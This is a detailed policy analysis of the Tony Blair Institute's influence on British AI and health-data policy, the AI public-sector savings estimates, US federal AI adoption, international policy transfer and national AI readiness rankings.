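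Geoghegan and colleagues used freedom of information requests to trace what happened next. Less than two months after the election, the health department invited Charlotte Refsum, TBI's health policy director and a contributor to the paper, to meet its digital policy chief, Felix Greaves. He asked her to help design a large public consultation on GP records and digital health ID. She then joined the official working group on data and technology for the ten-year plan. The published plan included a "health data research service" that would act as a single secure gateway, with the government providing most of the money and the Wellcome charity hosting it. TBI timed its summer party, co-hosted by the chair of NHS England, to coincide with the launch.

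TBI had made a specific proposal, met the relevant official and won a seat on the working group, and a similar policy followed. This is much better evidence of influence than any of the overlaps in Clifford's plan, but it looks weaker when considered alongside the other proposals and the working groups' own reports.

Cathie Sudlow, a professor at Edinburgh, also recommended a single national system for access to health data in England, by early 2026. She did so in *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (2024), a review for England's Chief Medical Officer, NHS England and the National Statistician. It was published on 8 November 2024, according to HDR UK's *Independent review maps a route to transform the UK's health data system* (2024). In a preface to the review, senior officials promised to use it to "develop a plan for a national health data research service for England". The government later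 adopted almost exactly that name.

Tim Ferris, one of the officials who signed, co-chaired Refsum's working group. The group first met in late November, after Sudlow had published, according to Digital Health News' *Members of data and tech group for 10 year health plan revealed*.

The group's own report, the UK government's *10 Year Health Plan working group* (2025) paper on data and technology, came out in December 2025, too late for Geoghegan and colleagues to use. Refsum's group took its recommendations on the data service from a separate group on research and life sciences. Sudlow and Clifford sat on the research group and nobody from TBI did, according to the membership list in the UK government's *10 Year Health Plan working groups*. The research group also set up six smaller groups with over 200 members, according to its report, the UK government's *10 Year Health Plan working group*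 (2025) paper on research, so TBI staff may still have contributed.

TBI can fairly claim to have been early, but its influence on the single point of access is unproven. Ten months before Sudlow's review, Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague suggested an NHS data trust, as Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair Institute calls for creation of NHS Data Trust* reports. However, TBI itself described a national catalogue that already served as a "front door" for finding health data, and the PHG Foundation's *The Sudlow Review* says several governments had committed to improving this area.

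The idea of centralising health data outside the NHS was more distinctive, and some experts opposed it. Rory Collins, who runs the research database UK Biobank, said that Scotland and Wales had centralised much of their data inside the NHS and that England should do the same. He thought NHS England already had the systems and skills, and lacked only secure long-term funding.

TBI's influence is plausible here, because few others seem to have made the proposal and TBI had good access to the decision-makers. The government adopted a milder version, with a charity as its partner instead of investors holding a 30% stake. The research group also recommended recovering the NHS's costs, while TBI had hoped for a commercial source of income. Geoghegan and colleagues overstate the match when they write that TBI wanted the data itself hosted outside the NHS. TBI proposed moving the access service and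 leaving the records with the organisations that held them.

Refsum may have had more influence on a different policy, the patient record. In August 2024 she was the lead author of a Tony Blair Institute paper calling for a digital health record for every citizen. In *Government should introduce a Digital Health Record for every citizen*, the institute asked Lord Darzi to consider the proposal in his review of the NHS. Refsum's working group later recommended a "Single Patient Record".

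The group's choice of supplier is evidence against the suspicion that TBI was promoting Oracle, the company of its donor Larry Ellison. TBI's August paper had been more favourable to Oracle's system than to Palantir's, but Refsum's group recommended expanding the use of Palantir's NHS platform, even though this meant overcoming objections from privacy campaigners. But Refsum was only one of 19 members, and her co-chair, Ming Tang, ran data and analytics at NHS England, which uses the platform.

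### The National Data Library

Labour had promised a National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto, when it was little more than an idea. Clifford took the promise as given and recommended open calls for new data sets, guidelines for releasing data that AI developers could use, and offers of computing time combined with access to data. He also suggested creating artificial versions of the most sensitive data sets to protect privacy.

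Blair lobbied for the library in person. Documents that Geoghegan and colleagues obtained show that he met Kyle privately and presented AI as the only way to raise Britain's productivity and growth. He stressed the library's importance and encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology. In May 2025 Kyle emailed his officials, telling them to work with TBI on the library, and attached what he called TBI's "initial scoping work".

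The email is the most direct evidence in the British case, because in it a minister passed TBI's work to the officials designing a policy and told them to use TBI's help. It doesn't show how much of that work they used. Finding out would require comparing TBI's document with the officials' later designs, and the government hasn't published either. The email also came four months after Clifford's plan, so it can't explain the plan's recommendations on data.

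People still disagreed about what the library should be. Some wanted it to make data from across government available for training and running large language models. Many technical experts wanted to limit data pooling because of the privacy risks, and to ensure that Britain kept the benefits. TBI recommended linking data from the NHS, the tax authority and the benefits department, all of which are Oracle customers. Beeban Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, told Agência Pública that the government undervalued Britain's data because it listened to TBI and Oracle.

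The government responds that it engaged with a "wide range of stakeholders" and publishes ministers' outside meetings every quarter. TBI says it is impartial and that governments alone choose their suppliers. The working groups partly support the government's account, since they included hospitals, charities, patient groups and companies, and TBI had one seat. But the quarterly lists don't show what Blair said to Kyle, which reporters learned from a freedom of information request.

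By January 2026 the library had over £100m in funding, guidelines for preparing government data for AI and a first open call for ideas, all of which closely follow Clifford's recommendations. None of the steps ministers had announced involved pooling citizens' records across departments to train language models, so at that point the plans were closer to the more cautious version of the library.

### What other institutes wanted

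The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect people, had been arguing since 2023 for stronger regulation. It wanted the government to give regulators more money, legally require them to apply its AI principles, and consider creating an ombudsman for people harmed by AI. Clifford also recommended more funding for regulators, and the government has since announced funds of £3.6m and £8.9m, far less than the £2bn it committed to computing power.

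He didn't recommend the legal duty or the ombudsman. Instead, he wanted regulators to report each year on how they had enabled AI innovation and growth. He suggested that, if this failed, the government consider a central body that could let companies test AI products under licences overriding the usual rules. The government has since asked for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab", which would supervise products that current regulation holds back.

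The Institute for Government has long argued that the civil service should recruit more from outside and pay specialists more competitively. Clifford's recommendation on hiring matches this argument about as closely as it matches the TBI paper cited in its footnote. The idea was already common among people who study the civil service, and counting footnotes would miss the Institute for Government's contribution entirely.

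### Progress by January 2026

In the UK government's one-year update on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), ministers reported that they had met their commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. Those commitments were often weaker than Clifford's recommendations, so meeting them did not always mean carrying out his plan. For example, he recommended paying specialists 75% of the private-sector rate, but the government could meet its hiring commitment without doing so. It set up a team to recruit top AI researchers, and the update doesn't mention the pay benchmark.

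The biggest results were in infrastructure and skills. The government had designated five AI Growth Zones, opened a supercomputer in Bristol and worked with companies to deliver more than a million AI courses. It credited the zones with £28.2bn in investment, but didn't estimate how much of that companies would have spent in Britain anyway. The list also included the service that TBI and Sudlow had both called for, with up to £600m in funding from government and Wellcome.

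The safety recommendation led to more funding but no new law. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, received £240m, employed more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. A year earlier, ministers had also promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful models and said they intended to give the institute legal status, but they now reported no progress on either.

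Later in 2026 the government abolished the department that had made most of these promises, leaving other ministries to handle any of the remaining 12 actions it hadn't finished.

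## How AI plans become use in public services

A government can meet most of the commitments in its AI plan without changing how staff in its benefits offices work. *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) and the AI company Faculty, proposes changing that work by using AI to sort new claims for Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, so that caseworkers could handle them in a better order. People would still decide every claim. TBI calculated that if the tool let staff make 30% more decisions, they would clear the backlog in ten months, at an extra processing cost of under £100,000.

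That sum covers only having OpenAI's GPT-4 read the applications, at about 10p each. The department would also have to find a budget, buy or build the software, get its records into a usable form and train its caseworkers. It would need to check that the tool didn't push some disabled people to the back of the queue, and make someone responsible if it did.

### Money, data, staff and permission

American agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the financial year begins, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). An agency that wanted money for an AI tool from October 2026 had to start planning around April 2025 and guess what AI would be able to do by then. A central technology fund can provide money sooner, but it generally expects agencies to repay it, which may discourage them from applying.

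Approval rules suit software that rarely changes. A federal system needs a security assessment before it can run, and a major update usually requires another. Even asking the public for feedback on a tool can require White House budget office clearance, which takes six to nine months.

Data work can cost more than the AI itself. TBI estimated that linking the British government's data would cost £1.25bn to £2.5bn, and assumed that data work takes up half to three-quarters of a typical AI project. It left out the cost of replacing old IT systems, which might be another £10bn over five years, on the grounds that lower maintenance bills would cover it.

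Governments also have trouble hiring people who can run these projects. TBI cited a figure showing that 37% of the British civil service's recruitment campaigns for digital and data jobs failed. Brookings found that just under 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs US federal agencies had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Agencies have advertised only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025.

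A project also needs a senior person willing to take the blame if it fails. Federal technologists who had turned a pilot into a working system told Brookings that a supervisor had explicitly allowed them to experiment. The Tony Blair Institute wanted an "AI Mission Control" in 10 Downing Street, reporting to the prime minister. The British government instead moved the team that Laura Gilbert had run there into the technology department, which no longer exists.

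Some of the caution is reasonable. Brookings points to failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused severe financial and psychological hardship. The Dutch failure helped bring down the government.

### What 26 European strategies planned to fix

National strategies address some of these obstacles much more than others. In *Policy initiatives for Artificial Intelligence-enabled government*, Van Noordt, Medaglia and Tangi (2023) read 26 strategies from 25 European countries, collected up to February 2022. They found 816 passages that set out a way to increase the use of AI in public administration itself, and sorted them into 15 types. Some passages fitted more than one type, which gave 1,050 entries in all.

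| Type of measure | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better access to data and better data management | 177 | 16.9% |
| Ethical principles and guidance | 126 | 12.0% |
| Partnerships with companies | 121 | 11.5% |

These three types account for about 40% of the entries. Van Noordt and colleagues found few measures to increase governments' own capacity or funding, two of the obstacles that Brookings found in Washington.

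Nearly 39% of the entries in Hungary's strategy concerned data, and the researchers warn that countries with such a focus on data may neglect money, expertise, law and administrative culture. A quarter of the entries in the British and Italian strategies were about working with companies. Some strategies also treated government purchasing as a way to support local AI firms. A department that buys AI for this reason may get a system that suits the supplier better than the caseworkers.

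Almost half of the ethics measures came from the Netherlands, France, Finland and Norway. The measures were often vague, and many strategies did not make clear whether public bodies had to follow the principles or only companies did.

The researchers counted mentions, so a sentence promising to explore data sharing counts the same as a funded programme. They also left out anything a government did that wasn't in its strategy. A finance ministry may well have paid for AI staff through its ordinary budget, for example. Still, a ministry that writes a strategy can usually promise a data standard or an ethics guide itself, but needs someone else's agreement for money and staff. That would explain the pattern, and it would apply equally to strategies written since.

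### How TBI reached £37 billion a year

Think tanks can influence this stage by telling finance ministries how much AI will save. TBI's best-known estimate is in the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), which it published five days after Labour won the election. The calculation has five steps:

1. **Tasks.** TBI took 19,281 work tasks from O*NET, an American database of nearly 1,000 occupations, and had GPT-4 judge whether AI could do each one.
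2. **Time.** From these judgements it estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of the tasks of British public-sector workers and save a fifth of their time.
3. **Pay.** The public sector's wage bill was £240bn in 2022–23, and a fifth of that is £48bn.
4. **Exceptions.** TBI assumed no job cuts in professions with severe shortages, such as nurses, doctors and science teachers, which have 2.3 million workers. That lowered the saving to about a sixth of the wage bill, or £41bn.
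5. **Costs.** Running the AI would cost about £4bn a year in the long run, which leaves £37bn.

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* projects that the net saving would build up slowly. It would reach £10bn a year when this parliament ends and £34bn a year one parliament later, a sum that could cover everything Britain spends on defence. To make these savings, ministers would have to cut about a million posts over a decade. They could instead spend the gains on more frontline staff.

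A million posts is a sixth of the public-sector workforce. The cuts would fall only on the roughly 3.7 million workers outside the shortage professions, so more than one in four of them would lose their posts.

Reporters soon noticed that the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) had used GPT-4 to judge the tasks. In 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, compared the method to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. TBI had asked GPT-4 about each task in more than one way to make the answers more reliable, but Bender replied that "no amount of remixing will turn it into a sound empirical basis".

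A TBI spokesperson responded in PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) that TBI "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". TBI had written a set of rules for classifying tasks, refined them on about 200 test tasks and compared the model's answers with expert assessments and published experiments before applying the rules to the whole database. TBI described this as training a version of ChatGPT, but giving a model written rules in a prompt doesn't change the model. Blair had said at the launch that such figures have "no definitive precision".

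The full paper defends using ChatGPT as a kind of "wisdom of the crowd", because the model learned from so many people's writing. But crowds tend to be right when their members guess independently, and thousands of answers from one model are not independent. The Tony Blair Institute's comparison with a published study was a better argument. It had estimated time savings of 24.7% for management analysts and 19.5% for project managers, which it said were very close to what the study had measured.

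So Bender's criticism is too sweeping, because part of the estimate rests on experiments. But the experiments mostly tested office work such as writing and consulting. For jobs such as prison officer or social worker, TBI had much less evidence to check GPT-4 against. The test tasks were also only about 1% of the total, and a database of American jobs may describe British ones poorly.

AI has improved so much since 2024 that GPT-4 may well have underrated what AI can now do. The later steps of the calculation are harder to defend. TBI assumed that staff would save all the predicted time and that, outside the shortage professions, the government would turn all of it into lower pay costs. Halving either assumption gives these results:

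| Assumption | Gross saving | Running cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBI's estimate | £41bn | £4bn | £37bn |
| Staff save half the predicted time | £20.5bn | £4bn | £16.5bn |
| Staff save all of it, but only half becomes cash | £20.5bn | £4bn | £16.5bn |
| Both | £10.25bn | £4bn | £6.25bn |

The net saving falls by more than half each time because the government has to pay for the software and data whether or not staff save any time. If the gross saving were only a tenth of what TBI predicted, the programme would roughly break even. If managers kept all their staff and used the saved time to shorten waiting lists, there would be no cash saving to spend on the armed forces, though shorter waiting lists might be an excellent use of £4bn a year.

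TBI tested its result and correctly found it only somewhat sensitive to the cost and speed of the rollout. Doubling the running cost would still leave £33bn. The result depends much more on the share of saved time that turns into cash.

### The £40 billion and £45 billion estimates

TBI had already published a different figure, calculated without GPT-4, of £40bn a year in its May 2024 paper with Faculty. The estimate started with an internal analysis, cited by the National Audit Office, from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), then the civil service's technology unit. TBI took a third of the public sector's staff costs of £176.2bn, excluding local government, to get £58bn a year. It phased this in between 2025 and 2029, for a total of £199bn, and estimated costs of about £9.2bn. Subtracting those costs leaves an average of £38bn a year, which TBI rounded to "as much as £40 billion".

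In the same paper, TBI described the CDDO's finding in three ways: AI could improve up to a third of public-sector tasks, replace at least a third of routine tasks, or automate approximately a third of tasks. These are very different claims, because a task that AI only improves still needs an employee to do it.

The May and July papers give the same headline number but differ on how soon it would be reached, a difference that is hard to notice from their summaries. In May TBI implied a net gain of about £190bn over the first five years. Seven weeks later it put the cumulative saving after five years at £15bn. Part of the difference is that the May paper counted all productivity gains, while the July paper counted only savings to the budget.

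Ministers had reason to know about the May paper. The reviewers TBI thanked included Matt Clifford and Patrick Vallance, who were both working for the new government within two months.

In January 2025, the UK government's *State of digital government review* estimated the "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" from full digitisation at over £45bn a year, or 4–7% of public spending. The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets it right* reports that the consultancy Bain & Co. delivered the review, and that the review criticised departments' dependence on contractors and consultants.

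Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* explains that officials reached the figure by scaling up a CDDO analysis of central government, the NHS and the police to the whole public sector. Simplifying and automating work would save £36bn, moving services to cheaper online channels £4bn, and reducing fraud and error £6bn. The £36bn was the cautious end of a range up to £72bn, and the government set no date for any of the savings. Another minister put the fraud saving at £10bn, according to Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*, which would bring the total to £50bn.

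The government's £45bn and TBI's £40bn estimates therefore both draw on analysis by the CDDO, and neither is independent evidence for the other. Google, which sells AI to governments, commissioned another estimate. Its *AI could be the key to unlocking a more efficient UK* puts the savings at up to £38bn a year by 2030, based on research that included a survey of 415 public-sector workers. An official who saw £37bn, £38bn, £40bn and £45bn within a year could easily mistake them for four independent findings.

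Laura Gilbert, now at TBI, told MPs in March 2025 that the method behind the £45bn savings estimate was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She expected some easy gains, then a long tail of projects that would each take a lot of work to save perhaps 1%. Keir Starmer was less cautious in a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, saying the government could make "massive savings, £45 billion savings in efficiency".

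Its spending plans require departments to find almost £14bn of efficiency gains in public services by 2028–29, including £9bn in the NHS, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies. That is less than a third of the £45bn, and the gains don't all have to come from technology.

### What trials have measured

The British government tested Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, on its staff. On 2 June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the results at a London festival, where he appeared alongside Blair. According to Microsoft, the trial found that Copilot saved each user nearly two weeks a year.

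Two weeks is about 4% of a working year, or a fifth of the saving TBI had predicted. Even if every public-sector worker saved that much time and all of it became cash savings, the gross saving would be about £10bn. Copilot is a single tool and AI has improved a good deal since the trial, so a repeat might show a larger saving. However, most public-sector workers spend less time at a keyboard than civil servants do, and Microsoft has an obvious interest in the result.

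A controlled test produced different results. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study that aimed for a representative sample of British workers and used tasks from O*NET, the same database TBI had used. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) reports that people with AI scored 25% more points on average across four tasks than people without it, but there was no statistically significant difference in how long they took. On a task about monitoring processes, AI improved the quality of the work by 22% and had no effect on speed.

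Four tasks are too few to settle much, but they suggest that a calculation based on time misses some of what AI does. Better letters and fewer mistakes are worth having in a benefits office, but they reduce the wage bill only indirectly, by preventing appeals and repeat work.

The Department for Work and Pensions has longer-term results from an automation team it set up in 2017. TBI reported that by 2024 the team had processed 19 million transactions and saved over 2 million working hours and £54m. That is about £8m a year. Most of the team's work was simpler automation than today's AI, such as software that puts together bundles of evidence.

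Another way to estimate savings is to count the transactions that AI could help with. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, estimated in *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024) that central government carries out about a billion transactions with the public a year. They classed 143 million of these as complex and repetitive, and estimated that AI could largely automate 84% of that group. Saving one minute on each complex transaction would free about 2.4 million hours a year, or well over a thousand full-time jobs. Saving ten minutes would free more than ten thousand. These savings are useful but far smaller than a million posts, though the count leaves out schools, hospitals and councils.

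MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were also unconvinced. Their report *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the government spends £26bn a year on digital technology without a detailed, measurable plan for its digital reforms. The committee also questioned whether there was enough evidence for the claimed savings, according to *Parliamentary reports on frailty and the role of technology*, a summary for family doctors by Londonwide LMCs. It was worried about suppliers too, and urged ministers to use a 2027 break clause in Palantir's contract for the NHS data platform, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data*. Refsum's NHS working group had wanted to expand that platform.

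### What American agencies report

The United States has better records of where government uses AI, though they contain little about what it achieves. According to Brookings, the two 2025 White House budget office (OMB) memos cited in the AI Action Plan kept much of what the Biden administration had built. Agencies still have chief AI officers and publish inventories of their AI uses. For "high-impact" uses, they must also report on testing before launch, impact assessments, monitoring and ways to appeal. The administration also wants faster purchasing and closer work with companies.

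Brookings favours more AI in government, but it went through three years of these inventories and interviewed technologists with experience of eight agencies. It found rapid growth:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies reporting AI uses | 21 | 41 |
| Reported uses | 710 | More than 3,600 |

Large agencies accounted for 76% of the 2025 total, while the 11 small ones reported a total of 60 uses. Some of the growth probably comes from clearer reporting rules. Agencies also disagree about what counts as AI, and some listed ordinary statistical software. Of the uses with a stage listed in the inventories, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not been launched.

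Contractors had worked on 72% of the AI uses in full operation for which there was information about the developer. For projects not yet launched, the split between contractors and agencies' own staff was roughly even. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, or that they may be able to build prototypes but not run them at scale. If the second explanation is right, the shortage of technical staff gives contractors a great deal of influence over the systems the public gets.

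The reporting on risk is much worse. For over 85% of the high-impact systems in operation, agencies left out some of the information that an explicit OMB rule required about how they were limiting the risks.

The 2025 rules also narrowed the definition. The Biden administration had required extra information about systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Under Trump, a system counts as high-impact if its output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32, including software that helps FBI field offices sort threats, and upgraded eight. A tool that sorted disability claims, like the one TBI proposed, could easily fall outside the new definition because it would affect how long people wait but wouldn't decide their claims.

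Officials also apply the definition inconsistently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency marked a system as not high-impact whenever its output wasn't the principal basis for a decision, but the border agency marked similar systems as high-impact.

The Defense Department doesn't have to report its uses of AI, so the public mostly hears about them from officials. Fortune (2026) repeats a story from Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, about a short-staffed team that used the Pentagon's AI tool to write a report for Congress. The team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Glassman didn't say which report, so outsiders can't check the claim.

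The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that Trump set up in 2025, presented AI as a way to cut waste and jobs. *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, argues that this did little to change agencies' culture and made a difficult job harder. It advises the government to present AI as a way to improve services instead.

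TBI's £37bn in savings also depends on AI leading to about a million fewer posts. A government that announced the cuts in advance would be asking staff to help make their own jobs unnecessary.

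## How AI policy advice travels between countries

A government that wants an AI plan can read dozens of existing ones and can often hire people who helped write them. Political scientists use the term policy transfer for cases where officials in one country use ideas, institutions or programmes from another. In one of the best-known accounts, published in 2000, David Dolowitz and David Marsh place transfers on a scale from voluntary to coerced. Most fall in between. A minister may freely choose a foreign model, for example, but partly because a lender or trading partner would like it.

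Copying is the simplest kind of transfer, and it happens within countries too, as when US states reproduced TeachAI's school guidance almost word for word. Governments can also adapt a policy by keeping its aims but changing its form, as the Gulf states appear to have done with ethical principles that the European Union (EU) has written into law. Countries that want to join the EU face the strongest pressure, because they have to adopt its laws, including the AI Act. Albania, a candidate, has used AI to speed up that work, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026). Outside funding can also affect which ideas a country takes up. Nigeria launched its AI Scaling Hub in collaboration with the Gates Foundation, and Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) cite the hub as a sign that governments are acting on their strategies.

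Demand for help with AI policy can grow quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five African countries that published national AI documents in 2024: Ethiopia, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria and Zambia. Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Namibia followed in the first three months of 2025. Writing such a document takes people who understand computing, data law, energy and procurement. A small ministry may have few of them to spare, and even the White House science office depended heavily on one drafter.

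An outside institute can send a team that has written an AI plan before. But a ministry that lacks the specialists to write a plan will struggle to check one. A team that starts from its last client's plan may also carry over assumptions about power supplies or public records that don't hold in the new country. Dolowitz and Marsh call this inappropriate transfer.

### The Tony Blair Institute abroad

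The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) works in at least 45 countries, and by 2022 it was giving most of its clients technology support. Blair has often met a country's leader before his staff start work there, according to Agência Pública, which presumably makes it harder for a ministry to turn them away. Reporters spoke to more than a dozen former employees who had advised governments in nine Global South countries. Some said they had promoted products from Oracle, whose founder funds TBI, and others said they had recommended technology that didn't suit the country.

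In 2020, with Ethiopia close to civil war, Tony Blair Institute staff were drafting an AI policy for the country that called for self-driving cars. The draft praised Ethiopia's "ideal terrain variations" for testing them. One drafter commented, "So we're saying test in Ethiopia because of its challenging terrain…?" The proposal may never have reached a minister. Ethiopia published an AI policy in 2024, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of it with the draft.

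The relationship continued in July 2026, when Blair visited the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, which the government set up to build national expertise. The two sides agreed to expand their cooperation. allAfrica's *Tony Blair Backs Ai-Driven Public Service Reform* (2026), a report from the Ethiopian News Agency, mentions technical training and practical projects but no budget.

In Kenya, former staff complained that a broad range of work had shrunk to pushing Oracle's technology. One recalled that officials heard the pitch so often that they sarcastically called Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, "Uncle Larry". The joke suggests that the officials recognised a sales pitch and could discount it.

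Rwanda, where TBI has worked for more than 15 years, invited bids in 2021 for a new database system. The government said it had been paying Oracle "a very high cost for support and licensing" and wanted something affordable. Geoghegan and colleagues use the case to illustrate lock-in, where a customer can't afford to leave a supplier. A former TBI employee feared the same would happen to governments that took up Oracle cloud services, which would be free at first and charge later. But Ellison's large donations to TBI began only in 2021, so they can hardly explain bills that Rwanda was already paying. Rwanda was also clearly making its own purchasing decisions, as TBI says its clients do, since it was trying to leave Oracle.

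Marvin Akuagwuagwu, the former TBI analyst whose warnings about power supplies went unheeded, had the more basic objection that countries facing hunger and mass unemployment were being asked to commit to "fancy projects like using drones and AI".

TBI argues that poorer countries have a great deal to gain from AI because their public services have the largest gaps. It wrote *Delivering AI Impact* for the India AI Impact Summit, with a foreword by the top civil servant in India's technology ministry. The paper compares AI with industrialisation in the nineteenth century. Germany and Japan didn't lead the first wave of inventions, but they caught up by adopting proven technology and reorganising the state to use it. Today's low- and middle-income countries have fewer old computer systems to replace, and their people are keener on AI. In Indonesia, 78% think AI products have more benefits than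 drawbacks, compared with 37% in the United States, though TBI notes that optimism tends to be higher where people know less about AI.

The comparison is imperfect because Germany and Japan soon made their own locomotives, while a country that adopts AI now will mostly rent it. TBI reports that more than 90% of frontier models come from American and Chinese companies. It therefore advises governments to share computing power with their neighbours, use open-source models and set terms for data access and exit before signing contracts. It also warns them against pilots that can't grow and strategies unconnected to budgets or procurement.

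This is good advice, and it partly answers Akuagwuagwu, because it puts electricity, connectivity and records first. If the Ethiopian drafters had followed it in 2020, they would have dropped the self-driving cars early. The paper may differ from the former employees' accounts because TBI has learned, or because its publications are more careful than its work with clients. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing more of what it gives to clients.

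TBI may also find it harder to present itself as impartial among suppliers if it becomes one, because it would have a reason to recommend its own software, whoever its donors are. Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva report in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* that TBI has set up an "AI Incubator" to build decision-making tools for political leaders and sell them to client governments, particularly in the Gulf. Insiders said that Ellison had been expected to pay for it but decided not to, and one former employee said the products existed only on slides. TBI lost $4.3m in 2024 and later laid off dozens of staff. It declined to comment.

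### Rankings of national readiness

Advice can also reach governments through league tables rather than advisers. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, ranks 195 countries by how well their governments can use AI to benefit the public. Its 2025 edition combines 69 indicators into 14 dimensions, and those into six pillars. Iida and colleagues, who wrote it, call the framework "normative" because it covers what a government ought to consider to be ready, so a policy drafter with little time can use it as an outline.

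Uzbekistan has made the ranking a goal. The strategy its president approved on 14 October 2024 lists a place in the top 50 by 2030 as a key objective, according to UzDaily (2024). It also sets targets such as using AI in 10% of the services on the state's online portal. In August 2026 the president's office reported that the country had climbed 25 places to 62nd (President of the Republic of Uzbekistan, *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem*, 2026).

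Seventeen of those 25 places came in the 2024 edition, and an OECD database entry on the strategy presents the rise as recognition of Uzbekistan's efforts. The government approved the strategy less than three months before the end of that year, so it can't have carried out much of it by then. The scoring method is a likelier explanation. Until 2024 the index had three pillars, and *Data Critique*, a review on a University of California, Los Angeles website, explains that each score was a simple average of its parts. One of the government pillar's four parts was "vision", which Oxford Insights scored from international databases of AI strategies. A country that went from zero to full marks for vision would gain 25 points on that pillar and about 8 overall, without using any AI. Uzbekistan may have gained less if it already had some credit for a strategy in preparation.

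The 2025 edition is harder to please with a document. These are Uzbekistan's scores out of 100, from UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index*:

| Pillar | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 80.50 |
| Governance | 79.13 |
| Public-sector adoption | 64.42 |
| AI infrastructure | 45.87 |
| Resilience | 39.61 |
| Development and diffusion | 38.72 |
| Overall | 54.69 |

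Uzbekistan's overall score is lower than the simple average of its six pillars, 58.04, so the pillars on which it does well must count for less than the others. Policy is still an easier way to raise the score than infrastructure, which would take data centres and power lines. If policy counted for a full sixth of the total, a perfect policy score would add 3.25 points and take Uzbekistan to 57.94, though the real gain would be somewhat smaller. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the Philippines came 49th with 57.76. Egypt has a perfect score for policy capacity, as does the United Kingdom, and ranks 51st overall, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*.

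Chasing a ranking can do some good. Uzbek officials who want a better score now have to work on infrastructure and resilience, which they might otherwise have neglected. But they may also add measures to the strategy because the index counts them, and leave out local problems that it doesn't count. Digital Watch's *Uzbekinstan's strategy for the development of artificial intelligence technologies until 2030* notes that the strategy also promises national legislation based on "international best practices", which leaves open whose practices it will follow.

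Oxford Insights also advises governments, and its chief executive writes of having supported many of them as they explored AI. It therefore grades some potential clients, although there is no evidence that clients get better marks. In its *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2024), Oxford Insights warned that a change in a score cannot always be traced to a particular policy. Rankings can also change when the index is corrected. China was 6th in the version published in December 2025 and 8th in the corrected version a month later.

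### Aims travel more easily than the means to reach them

Governments that borrow from each other's strategies tend to adopt similar aims. In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) checked whether national strategies included the means to achieve their aims. They coded twelve kinds of aim and ten kinds of instrument, such as research funding or regulation, and scored each pairing from 0 to 3. A pairing scored 1 if both merely appeared in the strategy and 3 if the text explained how the instrument would serve the aim.

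Economic aims were best matched to policy instruments, with 85% of the strategies explicitly connecting competitiveness to research funding. Ethical AI was also an aim in 85%, but often with little detail and no matching instrument. Almost a third of the strategies included both workforce aims and training programmes without connecting the two. Van Noordt and colleagues found similarly vague ethics measures in European strategies.

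A government can easily copy a paragraph on fairness from another country's plan, but it needs a budget, staff and a law to set up a regulator. Borrowing may therefore explain some of the mismatch, although Azin and Zandhessami didn't test this. Strategies written without borrowing could have the same mismatch.

There are reasons to be cautious about the study. Azin and Zandhessami describe their sample as "15-20" strategies, and their table lists 20, all from 2021 or earlier and none from Africa. They call ethics the most common mismatch but also list ethics and regulation as one of the best-connected pairs, at 68%. Because they scored documents, a country that explained its plans clearly but never funded them would still score well.

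### Directives in the Gulf states

In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) applied Kingdon's multiple streams framework to six Gulf monarchies: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and Kuwait. They argue that open competition among proposals matters less there because leaders' directives, such as Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030, drive all three streams (problems, policies and politics). They then searched the six national AI strategies for problems such as dependence on oil, proposed solutions and signs of political backing.

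The three streams aligned best in the UAE and, to a lesser degree, in Saudi Arabia. Politics was the weak stream in Oman and Kuwait, where Albous and colleagues found little drive to turn the strategies into action. This is surprising if directives can substitute for competition, since both countries have a national vision from the top. The finding suggests that a ruler's backing is enough to get a strategy written, but carrying it out takes ministries, money and people, as it does in Britain.

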